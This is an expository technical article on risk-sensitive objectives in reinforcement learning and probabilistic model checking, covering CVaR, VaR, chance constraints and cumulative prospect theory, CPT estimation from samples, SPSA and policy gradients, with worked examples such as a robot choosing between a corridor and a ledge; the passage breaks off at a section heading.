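# Prospect-theoretic and other risk-sensitive objectives in reinforcement learning and probabilistic verification

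## Decision processes, temporal logic and measures of risk

Risk-sensitive decision theory concerns choices with uncertain results where more than the average result matters. A delivery robot, a traffic-light controller and an investor all face the same formal problem. Each course of action leads to a spread of possible results, and the agent needs a rule for ranking these spreads. Most work in artificial intelligence ranks them by their mean, and the alternatives come largely from other fields. Psychologists built cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to describe how people choose between gambles, and financial mathematicians built conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) to limit portfolio losses. Engineers often design to a maximum permitted probability of failure.

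Two branches of computer science apply these rules to sequences of decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, usually without knowing the probabilities that govern its surroundings. In probabilistic verification, an algorithm starts from a complete model of a system and computes what can happen in it and with what probability. Both commonly describe the system as a Markov decision process.

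### A robot, a corridor and a ledge

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, the actions available in each state, and fixed probabilities of moving to each next state after each action. Each move has a reward, which may be negative. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Suppose a robot carrying parcels to a desk reaches a junction, where it can take a corridor or a ledge above a stairwell. The corridor always leads to the desk and earns a reward of 7, which is 10 for the delivery minus 3 for battery use. Each time the robot tries the ledge, its wheels spin with probability 0.5 and it stays at the junction, free to choose again. It crosses to the desk with probability 0.495, for a reward of 9, and falls down the stairs with probability 0.005, for a reward of −100. The run ends when the robot reaches the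 desk or falls.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the corridor" or "always try the ledge". A policy can also be random or depend on the history, as in "try the ledge once, and take the corridor if the wheels spin". The return is the total reward collected in one run. Once the policy is fixed, the return depends only on chance, so each policy determines a probability distribution over returns.

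Under the corridor policy the return is always 7. Under the ledge policy the robot eventually crosses with probability 0.99 and falls with probability 0.01, since wheel-spins only delay the result. The mean return is 0.99 · 9 − 0.01 · 100 = 7.91, so an agent that maximises the mean takes the ledge. Over a thousand deliveries it falls about ten times and collects about 910 points more than it would in the corridor.

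The standard way to find this policy is the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. Writing V for the best mean return from the junction:

V = max{ 7, 0.495 · 9 + 0.005 · (−100) + 0.5 · V }

The solution is V = 7.91, with the ledge as the better action. The equation works because the mean total reward of a run is the mean of the next reward plus the mean of everything after it. Most of the objectives below lack this property.

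An operator who makes the trip thousands of times, and for whom 100 points reflects the price of a new robot, has no reason to object to the ledge. If a fall is worse than that, the obvious remedy is a larger penalty, and any penalty above 191 sends the robot down the corridor. But someone has to choose the number, and there may be no agreed way to weigh harm to a person at the bottom of the stairs against battery charge. However large the finite penalty, the two extra points per crossing still outweigh the expected loss from a fall if the probability of falling is small enough.

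### Utility, quantiles and tails

The oldest modification keeps the averaging and changes what it averages. Expected utility passes each possible return x, with probability p(x), through a utility function u:

EU(R) = Σ u(x) · p(x)

A concave u makes each further point worth less than the one before, which penalises spread. With u(x) = −exp(−0.05x), the corridor scores −0.70 and the ledge −2.12, so the corridor is preferred. The score is still linear in the probabilities, so a rise in the chance of falling from 0% to 1% lowers the score as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

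Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile. For a fraction α, such as 5%, it is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α:

VaR_α(R) = max{ x : P(R ≥ x) ≥ 1 − α }

For the ledge at 5% this gives 9, because the robot earns 9 in 99% of runs. The corridor gives 7, so VaR at this level favours the ledge by more than the mean does. The ledge would still get 9 if a fall lost a million points, because VaR depends only on whether falls are common enough to reach the quantile. The VaR of a combination can also exceed the sum of the separate VaRs, which *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) counts among VaR's "undesirable mathematical characteristics". For example, two independent ventures that each have a 4% chance of losing 100 each have a 5% VaR of zero. Together they have a 7.84% chance of at least one loss, so their combined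 VaR is a loss of 100.

CVaR averages over everything beyond the quantile:

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) · ∫ VaR_s(R) ds, with s running from 0 to α

CVaR is the mean return in the worst fraction α of runs. The worst 5% of runs on the ledge consist of the 1% that end in a fall and another 4% that go well, so the CVaR is (0.01 · (−100) + 0.04 · 9) / 0.05 = −12.8, compared with 7 for the corridor. CVaR therefore depends on how large the loss from a fall is. In the example of the two ventures, the CVaR is a loss of 80 for each venture alone and about 103 for the pair, well under the sum of 160.

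Rockafellar and Uryasev work with losses where this text uses returns, which flips the signs. They also assume a continuous distribution, for which CVaR is the average loss at or beyond the VaR. This fails for a robot with two possible returns. The average over all returns at or below 9 is 7.91 and the average over those strictly below 9 is −100, but neither is the average over the worst 5%. Computing that requires counting only part of the runs that return 9, as above. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to discrete distributions like this one, which matter in practice because models built from scenarios or finite samples are always discrete.

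A chance constraint leaves the objective alone and restricts the policies. It requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability:

P(condition holds) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose the condition is "the robot never falls", and the agent maximises the mean return among policies that violate it with probability at most δ. With δ = 2%, the ledge policy satisfies the constraint. With δ = 0.5% it does not, but the policy that tries the ledge once and then gives up does, since it falls with probability exactly 0.005. Its mean return is 7.455, which is higher than the corridor's. An agent under a chance constraint will often take as much risk as the constraint allows, because taking less would lower its mean return. Like VaR, the constraint ignores how bad the falls are.

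### Requirements over time

Real requirements have more structure than "never falls". For example, a robot may have to reach the desk, stay off the stairs until then, and return to the charger within ten minutes of every delivery. Temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It combines basic facts about states, such as "at the desk", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time, mainly "always" (□), "eventually" (◊) and "until". The formula □ ¬stairs ∧ ◊ desk means that the robot is never on the stairs and at some point reaches the desk. Every completed run either satisfies or violates a formula, so under a given policy each formula has a probability of being satisfied.

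Signal temporal logic (STL) is a variant that uses explicit time intervals and applies to quantities that vary continuously. An STL formula might require the robot to stay at least 20 centimetres from the edge for the first 30 seconds.

Probabilistic model checking is the computation of these probabilities from the model. The basic task is a reachability query, which asks for the probability of ever entering some set of states. For the robot, one such query is: what is the highest probability, over all policies, of eventually reaching the bottom of the stairs? Call it y. In the corridor the probability is 0. On the ledge the robot falls at once with probability 0.005, or returns to the junction with probability 0.5 and faces the same question again. Hence

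y = max{ 0, 0.005 + 0.5 · y }

and y = 0.01. The answer covers every possible policy, including randomised ones and those that depend on the history: none of them makes the robot fall more than once in a hundred runs on average. Simulation could only have suggested that figure. The calculation proves it, provided that the model's probabilities are right. For a model with millions of states the principle is the same, with one unknown per state, and software solves the system by repeated substitution or linear programming.

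### The CPT-value

Unlike all of these, CPT was meant to describe how people choose, not to advise them on how to choose well (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992, *Advances in Prospect Theory*). It assigns a single number, the CPT-value, to each distribution of outcomes and predicts that people pick the option with the highest CPT-value.

Outcomes count as gains or losses relative to a reference point x₀, often the status quo. A value function v then converts the difference y = x − x₀ into subjective value:

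v(y) = y^0.88 for y ≥ 0

v(y) = −2.25 · (−y)^0.88 for y < 0

A gain of 10 is worth 7.59 and a loss of 10 is worth −17.07. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Leaving probability weighting aside, this favours risk aversion over gains and risk-seeking over losses, since a person already facing a large loss suffers relatively little from a larger one.

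The theory also distorts probabilities, through a weighting function:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains (written w⁺) and c = 0.69 for losses (w⁻). It raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones: w⁺(0.01) is about 0.055, and w⁺(0.95) is about 0.793. These constants, which much of the later literature treats as standard, are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the formula between probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.95. Below that range, they write, people may find small probabilities "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". Anyone who applies the formula to a one-in-a-thousand accident is extrapolating.

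The function w does not act on the probability of each outcome. It acts on cumulative probabilities, and each outcome receives the difference between two of them as its decision weight π(x):

π(x) = w⁺(P(R ≥ x)) − w⁺(P(R > x)) for a gain x

π(x) = w⁻(P(R ≤ x)) − w⁻(P(R < x)) for a loss x

CPT(R) = Σ π(x) · v(x − x₀)

The probabilities of gains accumulate from the best outcome downwards, and those of losses from the worst upwards. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die roll in which the player receives the number rolled in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. Each face has probability 1/6, but the 6 gets the weight w⁺(1/6) = 0.239, the 4 gets w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6) = 0.097, and the 2 gets w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3) = 0.085. An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank as well as its probability, and the extremes receive the most weight.

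Weighting cumulative probabilities repairs a fault in the original prospect theory of 1979, which transformed each outcome's probability separately. Consider a lottery with ten equally likely prizes of 9.10, 9.20 and so on up to 10.00 euros. Separate weighting would give each prize a weight of w⁺(0.1) = 0.186, for a total of 1.86, and the lottery would score above 13. A certain 10 euros scores only 7.59, so the lottery would rank far higher even though it never pays more than 10 euros and usually pays less. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an option at least as likely as another to reach every possible threshold should not rank below it. The 1979 theory avoided this problem by covering only gambles with few outcomes and assuming that people first discard obviously inferior options.

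With cumulative weights no such assumption is necessary. For gains x₁ < x₂ < … above a reference point of zero, regrouping the sum gives

Σ w⁺(P(R ≥ xᵢ)) · (v(xᵢ) − v(xᵢ₋₁)), with x₀ = 0

Every bracket is positive and w⁺ is increasing, so raising the chance of reaching any threshold can only raise the total. The same argument works for losses. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that the newer theory can no longer explain why people sometimes choose an inferior option when its inferiority is hard to see.

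With the reference point at zero, the robot's corridor has a CPT-value of 5.54 and the ledge has a CPT-value of 1.17. The ledge's value is lower because the 1% chance of falling receives a weight of 4%, and loss aversion more than doubles the negative value of the fall.

Returns that vary continuously need an integral in place of the sum. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, write

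CPT(R) = ∫ w⁺(P(u⁺(R) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻(P(u⁻(R) > z)) dz

where both integrals run from zero to infinity, u⁺(R) is the subjective size of the gain (zero if there is none) and u⁻(R) that of the loss. With undistorted probabilities, linear value and no loss aversion, the formula returns the ordinary mean, and a suitable choice of weighting function turns it into CVaR.

### Two bets

*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which someone finds a coupon for a bet and chooses between a safe and a risky option. The safe bet pays 20 euros with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing. The risky bet costs an extra 5 euros and, net of that payment, yields a gain of 50 euros with probability 0.51, nothing with probability 0.05 and a loss of 5 euros with probability 0.44. The mean gains are 19 and 23.3 euros,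 so an agent that maximises the mean takes the risky bet, whereas most people, according to the paper, take the safe one.

For the safe bet, v(20) = 13.96 and w⁺(0.95) = 0.793, which gives a CPT-value of 11.07. For the risky bet, the gain contributes v(50) · w⁺(0.51) = 31.27 · 0.4258 = 13.31. The loss is the worst outcome, so its weight is w⁻(0.44) = 0.4166, and it contributes −9.27 · 0.4166 = −3.86. The total is 9.45. The safe bet therefore has the higher CPT-value, which matches the choice most people make.

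Brihaye and colleagues report 10.19 for the risky bet, but their own definition and parameters give 9.45. Giving the loss the weight w⁻(0.49) − w⁻(0.05) reproduces their figure. That weight accumulates probability from the zero outcome down to the loss, whereas their definition starts at the worst outcome. Both figures give the same ranking.

The preference for the safe bet is due to loss aversion. If the loss-aversion factor is 1 instead of 2.25, the risky bet has the higher CPT-value, 11.60 against 11.07. The safe bet is preferred only if the factor is at least about 1.3. The choice also depends on the reference point. If the bettor regards the 5 euros as already gone, every outcome moves up by 5 and the risky bet no longer contains a loss. The CPT-values become 14.33 for the safe bet and 14.59 for the risky one, so the choice reverses even though the payoffs and probabilities are the same.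 CPT does not specify a reference point, so anyone who builds an agent on it has to choose one.

The paper then supposes that the person finds two coupons and bets twice. Maximising the mean leads to the risky bet both times. When CPT is applied to the combined winnings, one bet of each kind is the best of the four fixed plans. The recomputed values are 21.89 for one of each, 21.79 for safe twice and 20.49 for risky twice. The paper has 21.99, 21.79 and 21.18, and the same reversed accumulation accounts for the differences. The safe bet offsets a loss on the risky one. With 20 euros in hand, losing 5 still leaves a gain, and the chance of ending below zero falls from 44% to 2.2%.

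A policy can also depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose the bettor starts with the risky bet, repeats it after winning 50 and otherwise switches to the safe one. This policy has a CPT-value of 24.91, higher than that of any of the four fixed plans. The best second bet depends on how the first turned out, even though the odds on offer are identical. If the bettor were maximizing the mean, past winnings would not matter. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) makes the same point in general terms: the CPT-value of the total return satisfies no Bellman equation, so one cannot compute it state by state while ignoring what came before.

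A whole-run objective applies a risk measure once, to the distribution of the final outcome, as in the two-coupon calculation. A step-by-step objective applies the measure at every transition, to the immediate reward plus the already adjusted value of the next state, which restores a Bellman equation. The two can give different values even in a two-step problem. In an example from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the CVaR of the cost at the 50% level is 3 for the whole run and 4 step by step.

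## Estimating prospect-theoretic value from samples: the 2016 traffic-signal study

Unlike the bettor with two coupons, a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't know the odds and has only the returns of the runs it has tried. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2016, Prashanth and colleagues presented an algorithm for maximising the CPT-value under these conditions. By their own account, they were the first to combine CPT with reinforcement learning. They use the whole-run objective. Lin had instead examined, in the 2013 doctoral thesis *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, which CPT-based criteria have the recursive structure that dynamic programming (solving a problem backwards, state by state) needs.

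An agent needs only a running total and a count to estimate a mean return, because the amount each return adds to the total doesn't depend on the others. Under CPT, a return of 12 gets a large weight if it is the best in the batch and a smaller one if there are better returns, so a new return can change the weights of all the old ones. Estimating the CPT value therefore requires the whole distribution of returns.

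This dependence on rank also rules out a Bellman equation. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a common technique for CVaR and some utilities, which is to add the reward collected so far to the state. This is enough for expected utility, because the accumulated reward and future rewards together determine the utility of the run. With probability weighting, the weight of a final return also depends on how likely better or worse returns are in branches that the run never entered. Lepel and Barakat prove that the agent still needs no more of its history than the accumulated reward. However, it cannot determine the best action in one state without knowing what it would do in the others.

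### Sorting and weighting the returns

The estimator replaces the unknown probabilities in the CPT formula with observed frequencies. Sort the n sampled returns from worst to best and write X₁ for the worst and Xₙ for the best. The weight of the i-th return is then

w⁺((n + 1 − i)/n) − w⁺((n − i)/n) if it is a gain

w⁻(i/n) − w⁻((i − 1)/n) if it is a loss

Multiply each weight by the subjective value of the return and add up. Suppose a commuter makes five trips under new traffic lights and, compared with the old ones, saves 12, 6 and 4 minutes on three of them and loses 2 and 10 minutes on the others. With the standard parameters:

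| Minutes saved | Subjective value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.906 | 0.261 | 2.322 |
| 6 | 4.839 | 0.109 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 3.387 | 0.104 | 0.352 |
| −2 | −4.141 | 0.135 | −0.557 |
| −10 | −17.068 | 0.257 | −4.387 |

The estimate is −1.74, although the commuter saves 2 minutes per trip on average. It is negative because the best and worst trips each get about a quarter of the weight, and loss aversion makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size.

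A preprint of the 2016 paper uses a slightly different sum, which drops the best return and moves its weight to the second best. This sum gives −3.31 on these five trips. The difference vanishes as n grows. The 2018 journal version, *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework* by Jie, Prashanth and colleagues, uses the formula above.

### How many runs it takes

The number of runs needed depends on how steep the weighting function is. If its slope never exceeds some constant (a Lipschitz function), a small error in a frequency causes at most a proportionally small error in the weight. An error of at most ε then takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, as for an ordinary mean. The standard curve has infinite slope at 0 and 1, so it satisfies only the weaker Hölder condition

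|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ H · |x − y|^α

where α is 0.61 for gains. (This α has nothing to do with the tail fraction in CVaR.) The guarantee now asks for on the order of 1/ε^(2/α) runs. Halving the error multiplies the number of runs by 2^(2/0.61), or about 9.7, instead of 4.

The preprint states this guarantee as Proposition 2, with M for the largest possible subjective value. If n is at least ln(1/δ) · 4H²M²/ε^(2/α), the error is at most ε with probability greater than δ. That cannot be right, since it would take 458 times as many runs to be 1% confident as to be 99% confident. The probability should be 1 − δ, and Prashanth and colleagues have it that way in their conference slides. The constant is off as well. Switching from minutes to seconds multiplies M and ε by the same factor and should leave n alone, but in this formula it changes n whenever α is below 1. The bound that Jie and colleagues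 give in the journal does not have this problem:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2n · (ε/(HM))^(2/α))

For subjective gains between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives 738 runs with undistorted probabilities and about 172,000 with the standard weighting function for gains.

Jie and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on the order 1/ε^(2/α) for every Hölder weighting function. Their proof uses a nearly fair coin and a function that is vertical at 1/2, where observed frequencies fluctuate the most, whereas the standard curve is steep only near 0 and 1, where they fluctuate the least. For an event of small probability p, the slope of w⁺ grows like p^(−0.39), while the typical error of the observed frequency is about √(p/n). The product is of order p^0.11/√n, which stays below 1/√n however rare the event. So with bounded subjective values, the typical error for the standard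 curve shrinks at the ordinary rate, and halving it takes about four times as many runs, rather than the 9.7 times as many required by the general guarantee. Jie and colleagues separately show the 1/ε² rate for returns with finitely many possible values.

### Two evaluations per step

With an estimate of the CPT-value in hand, the agent still has to improve its policy. Prashanth and colleagues describe the policy by a list of d adjustable numbers and look for the direction in which changing them raises the CPT-value fastest, the gradient. Nudging each number separately would take at least d + 1 evaluations. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) takes two, whatever d is:

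1. Pick a random sign, +1 or −1, for each number.
2. Shift all the numbers at once by a small step δ in the direction of their signs, run a batch of simulations and estimate the CPT-value.
3. Do the same with every shift reversed.
4. For each number, divide the difference between the two estimates by 2δ times its sign.

Suppose there are two parameters and the true gradient is (3, 1). If the signs agree, the method estimates (4, 4), and if they differ, it estimates (2, −2). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is (3, 1). The errors cancel because the signs are independent, so taking many small steps along these estimates increases the objective on average.

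The estimated CPT-value is biased for any finite batch because w is not linear, and step 4 divides that bias by δ, which has to shrink as training proceeds. The batch size m must therefore grow fast enough for m^(α/2) · δ to go to infinity. With the paper's step sizes and α = 0.61, growing m as the cube root of the iteration number is just fast enough. (Both versions of the paper give a recipe for choosing the growth rates that reverses the required inequality.) Under this condition the policy converges to a point where no small change helps, which may be only a local optimum. The journal version adds a slower method that finds the global optimum. It samples many candidate policies, keeps those with the highest estimated CPT-values and samples the next candidates near them.

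This procedure does not use the individual steps within a run. A conference reviewer of the paper by Prashanth and colleagues therefore objected to presenting it as reinforcement learning, since the same method would tune any system with random output. Later gradient methods use the individual actions in each run.

### The traffic lights

Prashanth and colleagues apply the method to traffic lights in a simulated road network. The lights respond to queue lengths, how long each lane has been on red and the delays on each path through the network. The reference point for a path is its delay under lights with a fixed timetable, so a shorter delay is a gain and a longer one a loss. They maximise the average CPT-value over the paths, weighted by traffic, with the standard parameters.

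The researchers trained three controllers with SPSA. The first maximised the CPT-value, the second used the CPT value function with undistorted probabilities, and the third used the plain mean. Training took 200 iterations, each with two simulations of 500 steps. They then tested each controller in 100 simulations of 1,000 steps. The CPT-values in these tests clustered around 30 for the first controller, −105 for the second and −235 for the third, compared with −46.14 for the timetable lights.

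The ranking is unsurprising because, as another reviewer pointed out, the two losing controllers were trained to optimise something other than the measure used to rank them. It is odd, though, that both did worse than fixed-time lights, which do not react to traffic. A controller that actually minimised average delay should not leave drivers so much worse off than fixed-time lights do, so the gap may be due as much to poor training as to the choice of objective.

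Jie and colleagues ran a new, larger experiment for the journal version, on a junction with four entry points and twelve paths. They trained for 500 iterations with simulations of 5,000 steps and averaged the results over ten simulations. The CPT lights had a mean delay of 116.21, 4% longer than the 111.67 for lights trained on the mean, but their CPT-value was 12% higher, at 59.91 against 53.31. On one path, the histogram of delays extends to about 525 under the mean-trained lights and only to about 155 under the CPT lights.

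This result is more believable, and many drivers might accept a small rise in the average wait in exchange for cutting off the longest waits. But the experiment leaves out the second controller from 2016, so we can't tell whether probability weighting made the difference or whether the reference point and loss aversion would have been enough. Both experiments also fixed the length of the simulations, which the convergence theorem does not allow for. Neither asked drivers to rate anything, and the slides list a crowdsourcing experiment to check CPT against real people as future work.

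### Do inflated probabilities protect against a wrong model?

The 2016 preprint also claims that CPT "can account for modeling errors" because it inflates small probabilities. The example is a choice between a stock that gains $10,000 with probability 0.001 and one that is certain to gain $11. Maximising the mean favours the certain gain, because the risky stock's expected gain is only $10. If the true probability is 0.002, the risky stock's expected gain is $20, so an error of 0.001 in the model changes the decision.

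With the standard parameters, the risky stock has a CPT-value of about 48 at the lower probability and 72 at the higher, and the sure gain has 8.2. The choice no longer changes between those two probabilities but at about 0.000054, so a CPT agent whose model puts the probability at 0.00005 when it is actually 0.0001 makes the same kind of mistake from an error twenty times smaller. CPT reduces the effect of relative errors, since doubling a small probability raises its weight by about half, but it only moves the probability at which the decision changes and never eliminates it.

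The distortion can make the agent more or less cautious. In this example it makes a long shot more attractive, which is the opposite of caution if the model exaggerates the chance of winning. With rare losses it does push towards caution, but only for losses the model contains, since w(0) = 0. Likewise, an estimate from sampled runs ignores any loss that doesn't occur in the sample. A batch of 100 runs on the robot's ledge contains no fall 37% of the time. The estimated CPT-value is then 6.91, which is higher than the corridor's 5.54, although the ledge's true value is 1.17.

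The journal version omits the remark and gives an example of the opposite. Jie and colleagues compare normally distributed returns and find that CPT prefers a mean of 0.5 with a spread of 6 to a mean of 2.5 with a spread of 2. They state a loss factor of 0.25, so losses count a quarter as much as gains. With the usual 2.25, the gamble with the wider spread scores below zero and the preference reverses. The abstract of *Deep CPT-RL* (2021) still presents CPT as a safety measure, suggesting that human-like attention to rare events "may prevent catastrophic outcomes in unfamiliar settings", though this can only work for events the agent has some record of.

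### Prospect theory inside Q-learning

*Prospect-theoretic Q-learning* (Borkar and Chandak, 2021) drops the whole-run objective so that values can again be computed recursively. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values, one for each action in each state. After each move, it shifts the entry for the action taken towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Borkar and Chandak's version first passes that future value through an S-shaped curve u, which is steep around the reference point and flat far from it. It does not reweight probabilities, so it uses only part of CPT.

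The method converges, but where it ends up can depend on where it starts. Consider a single state with a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, whose undistorted value is 10. If u(x) = 10/(1 + e^(−2(x−5))), the estimate Q settles where

Q = 1 + 0.9 · u(Q)

This has one stable solution near 10 and another near 1. An agent whose initial estimate is below about 4.9 values the future at almost nothing and ends near 1, while a more optimistic agent with the same experience ends near 10. Chandak (2020), in slides titled *Prospect Theoretic Q-Learning*, reports the same pattern in randomly generated problems with 2 to 100 states, where steep curves usually gave two end points. A hand-built four-state system had four. If the slope of u stays below 1 divided by the discount factor, there is only one end point, so a designer can distort future value up to that limit without the starting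 estimate affecting the result.

Other work keeps more of the theory. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) gives a Q-learning rule that uses the full CPT-value at every step. Some of the behaviour that prospect theory describes may also emerge without being built in. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026), an ordinary Q-learner was trained for 500,000 episodes in a process where reaching a catastrophic state ends the run. The values it learned were S-shaped and had a loss-aversion factor above 1, though its objective was the plain discounted mean.

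## Policy gradients for prospect-theoretic objectives

SPSA ignores what the agent did during a run, although the agent knows which actions it took and how probable its policy made them. For the mean return, the policy gradient theorem puts this information to work:

∇J(θ) = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here θ is the list of parameters, J(θ) is the mean return, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the action taken at step t after the history hₜ. Moving θ in the direction of the sum makes the actions of that run more probable. The REINFORCE algorithm multiplies the sum by the run's return, averages over many runs, and moves θ in the resulting direction, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did in its good runs.

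Lepel and Barakat prove a version for the CPT-value of the total return over a fixed number of steps. The formula is the same except that a factor φ(R) takes the place of R:

∇J(θ) = E[ φ(R) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

φ(r) = ∫ w⁺′(P(u⁺(R) > z)) dz − ∫ w⁻′(P(u⁻(R) > z)) dz

The first integral runs from 0 to u⁺(r), the second from 0 to u⁻(r), and w′ is the slope of the weighting function. φ(r) is the rate at which the CPT-value rises as probability moves from the reference point to the return r. This rate depends on the whole distribution of returns, so it changes whenever the policy does.

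For the five commuter trips of the previous section, with the standard parameters, the factors are:

| Minutes saved | Subjective value | φ | φ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.91 | 5.19 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 4.84 | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 0.47 |
| −2 | −4.14 | −2.59 | 1.30 |
| −10 | −17.07 | −12.44 | 1.24 |

REINFORCE would weight its updates by the minutes themselves. Under CPT, a lost minute moves the policy away from the sampled actions almost three times as strongly as a saved minute moves it toward them.

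### Where the factor comes from

The derivation is short if there are finitely many possible runs. Take the gains only, write Y for the subjective gain of a run, and let 0 = y₀ < y₁ < … be its possible values. The gain part of the CPT-value is then

J⁺ = Σₖ (yₖ − yₖ₋₁) · w⁺(P(Y ≥ yₖ))

The policy affects only the probabilities, so the chain rule gives

∇J⁺ = Σₖ (yₖ − yₖ₋₁) · w⁺′(P(Y ≥ yₖ)) · ∇P(Y ≥ yₖ)

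The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain θ. Hence

∇P(Y ≥ yₖ) = E[ 1{Y ≥ yₖ} · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore needs no model of the environment. A run with gain yᵢ contributes to the terms for y₁ up to yᵢ and to no others. Adding up their coefficients gives the first integral in φ, and losses work the same way with the opposite sign.

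With undistorted probabilities, the slope is 1 everywhere and φ(r) is the subjective value of r. If that value is also linear, with no loss aversion and a reference point of zero, then φ(r) = r and the result reduces to the ordinary policy gradient theorem. Distortion risk measures are another special case, with linear utility and weighting functions linked by w⁺(p) = 1 − w⁻(1 − p). A designer who wants strong pessimism about rare losses must therefore accept a matching treatment of rare gains, whereas CPT lets the designer choose the two functions independently.

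### The algorithm

Each update of the policy goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy m times and record the actions and returns.
2. Run it another n times, convert the returns to subjective gains and losses, and sort them.
3. For each of the first m runs, go up from zero to its own subjective gain through the sorted gains. Multiply each gap by the slope of w⁺ at the fraction of the n runs that lie above it, and add up the products. Do the same for losses and subtract. The result estimates φ.
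4. Multiply each estimate by the run's sum of ∇ log π, average over the m runs, and move θ a small step in that direction.

Compared with REINFORCE, the extra work is the second batch and the sorting.

For weighting functions whose slope changes smoothly, Lepel and Barakat show that estimating the gradient to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² runs. The estimate of φ is biased for finite n, so the policy converges exactly only if both batches keep growing. Unlike the batches in SPSA, they can grow arbitrarily slowly.

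The policy's parameters converge to the set of points where the gradient is zero. Reaching a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ runs. Such a point may be a poor local optimum, because even the mean return is generally not concave in the policy's parameters, and the bends in the CPT value and weighting functions add further local optima.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

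An agent that maximises the mean never needs to randomise, because a mixture of two policies scores the average of their scores. Under CPT a mixture can beat both. Take linear utility, the standard w⁺ and a choice between two actions. The first pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, and the second pays 24 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. As 24 is 10 plus another 14, the CPT-value of any mixture is

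10 · w⁺(P(R ≥ 10)) + 14 · w⁺(P(R ≥ 24))

| Policy | P(R ≥ 10) | P(R ≥ 24) | First term | Second term | CPT-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 0.3 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| Always the second action | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.84 | 3.16 |
| Fair coin | 0.175 | 0.025 | 2.44 | 1.28 | 3.73 |

Both terms are higher under the coin than their averages over the two rows above, the first by 0.19 and the second by 0.36. About two thirds of the advantage comes from the second term, the extra 14. Tossing the coin halves the chance of winning 24 but lowers its weight only from 0.132 to 0.091. The best mixture chooses the second action about 39% of the time and scores 3.74. The effect does not depend on linear utility. With the standard value function, the coin scores 2.66, compared with 2.42 and 2.16 for the two actions.

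The agent keeps this advantage only if it follows the result of the coin flip. Suppose the coin selects the second action. If the agent then recalculates, it gets a value of 3.16 for taking that action and 3.18 for switching, so it switches. An agent with a whole-run CPT objective therefore has to commit to its plan at the start.

The proof in Lepel and Barakat uses an artificial weighting function that gives half the total weight to the best 10% of outcomes. One action gives a reward of 1 for certain, and the other gives 0 or 1.5 with equal probability. Always taking the sure action scores 1, always gambling scores 1.08, and gambling one time in five scores 1.19. They also trained their algorithm on this problem, 100 times for each of several batch sizes. It approached the right mixture, with an error that shrank roughly as one over the square root of the batch size, but it gambled too often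 when batches were small.

### Remembering the reward so far

The best policy may also have to take past winnings into account, as the bettor with two coupons did. With undistorted probabilities, an agent with linear or exponential utility can ignore what it has already collected. With probability weighting, this no longer holds for exponential utility. In Lepel and Barakat's counterexample, the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a certain 1 and an even gamble between 0 and 2. The utility is 1 − exp(−x/2), with the same artificial weighting function. A policy that ignores the first payment scores at most 0.616, by gambling 40% of the time. A policy that gambles only after a payment of 1, when a win would bring the highest possible total, scores 0.625 by gambling 40% of the time in that case.

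The agent needs to know only the accumulated reward from its history, in addition to the current state and time. For any policy that depends on the full history, we can build a second one that uses only these three quantities. For each combination of them, it chooses each action with the same probability as the first policy does on average over the histories leading there. Both policies start with the same distribution over these combinations. If their distributions match at one step, they also match at the next, because the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The final returns therefore have the same distribution and the same CPT-value. The argument applies to every objective that depends only on the distribution of the total return. The second policy generally has to be random even if the first is not.

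In practice, a neural network takes the accumulated reward as an extra input. Lepel and Barakat compared policies with and without this input in a two-step problem, using 20 training runs for each. The input helped under a utility that was neither linear nor exponential, but made no difference under an exponential one. Most of their larger experiments omit it, so their policies may fall short of the best possible CPT-value even where training went well.

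### The steep ends of the weighting function

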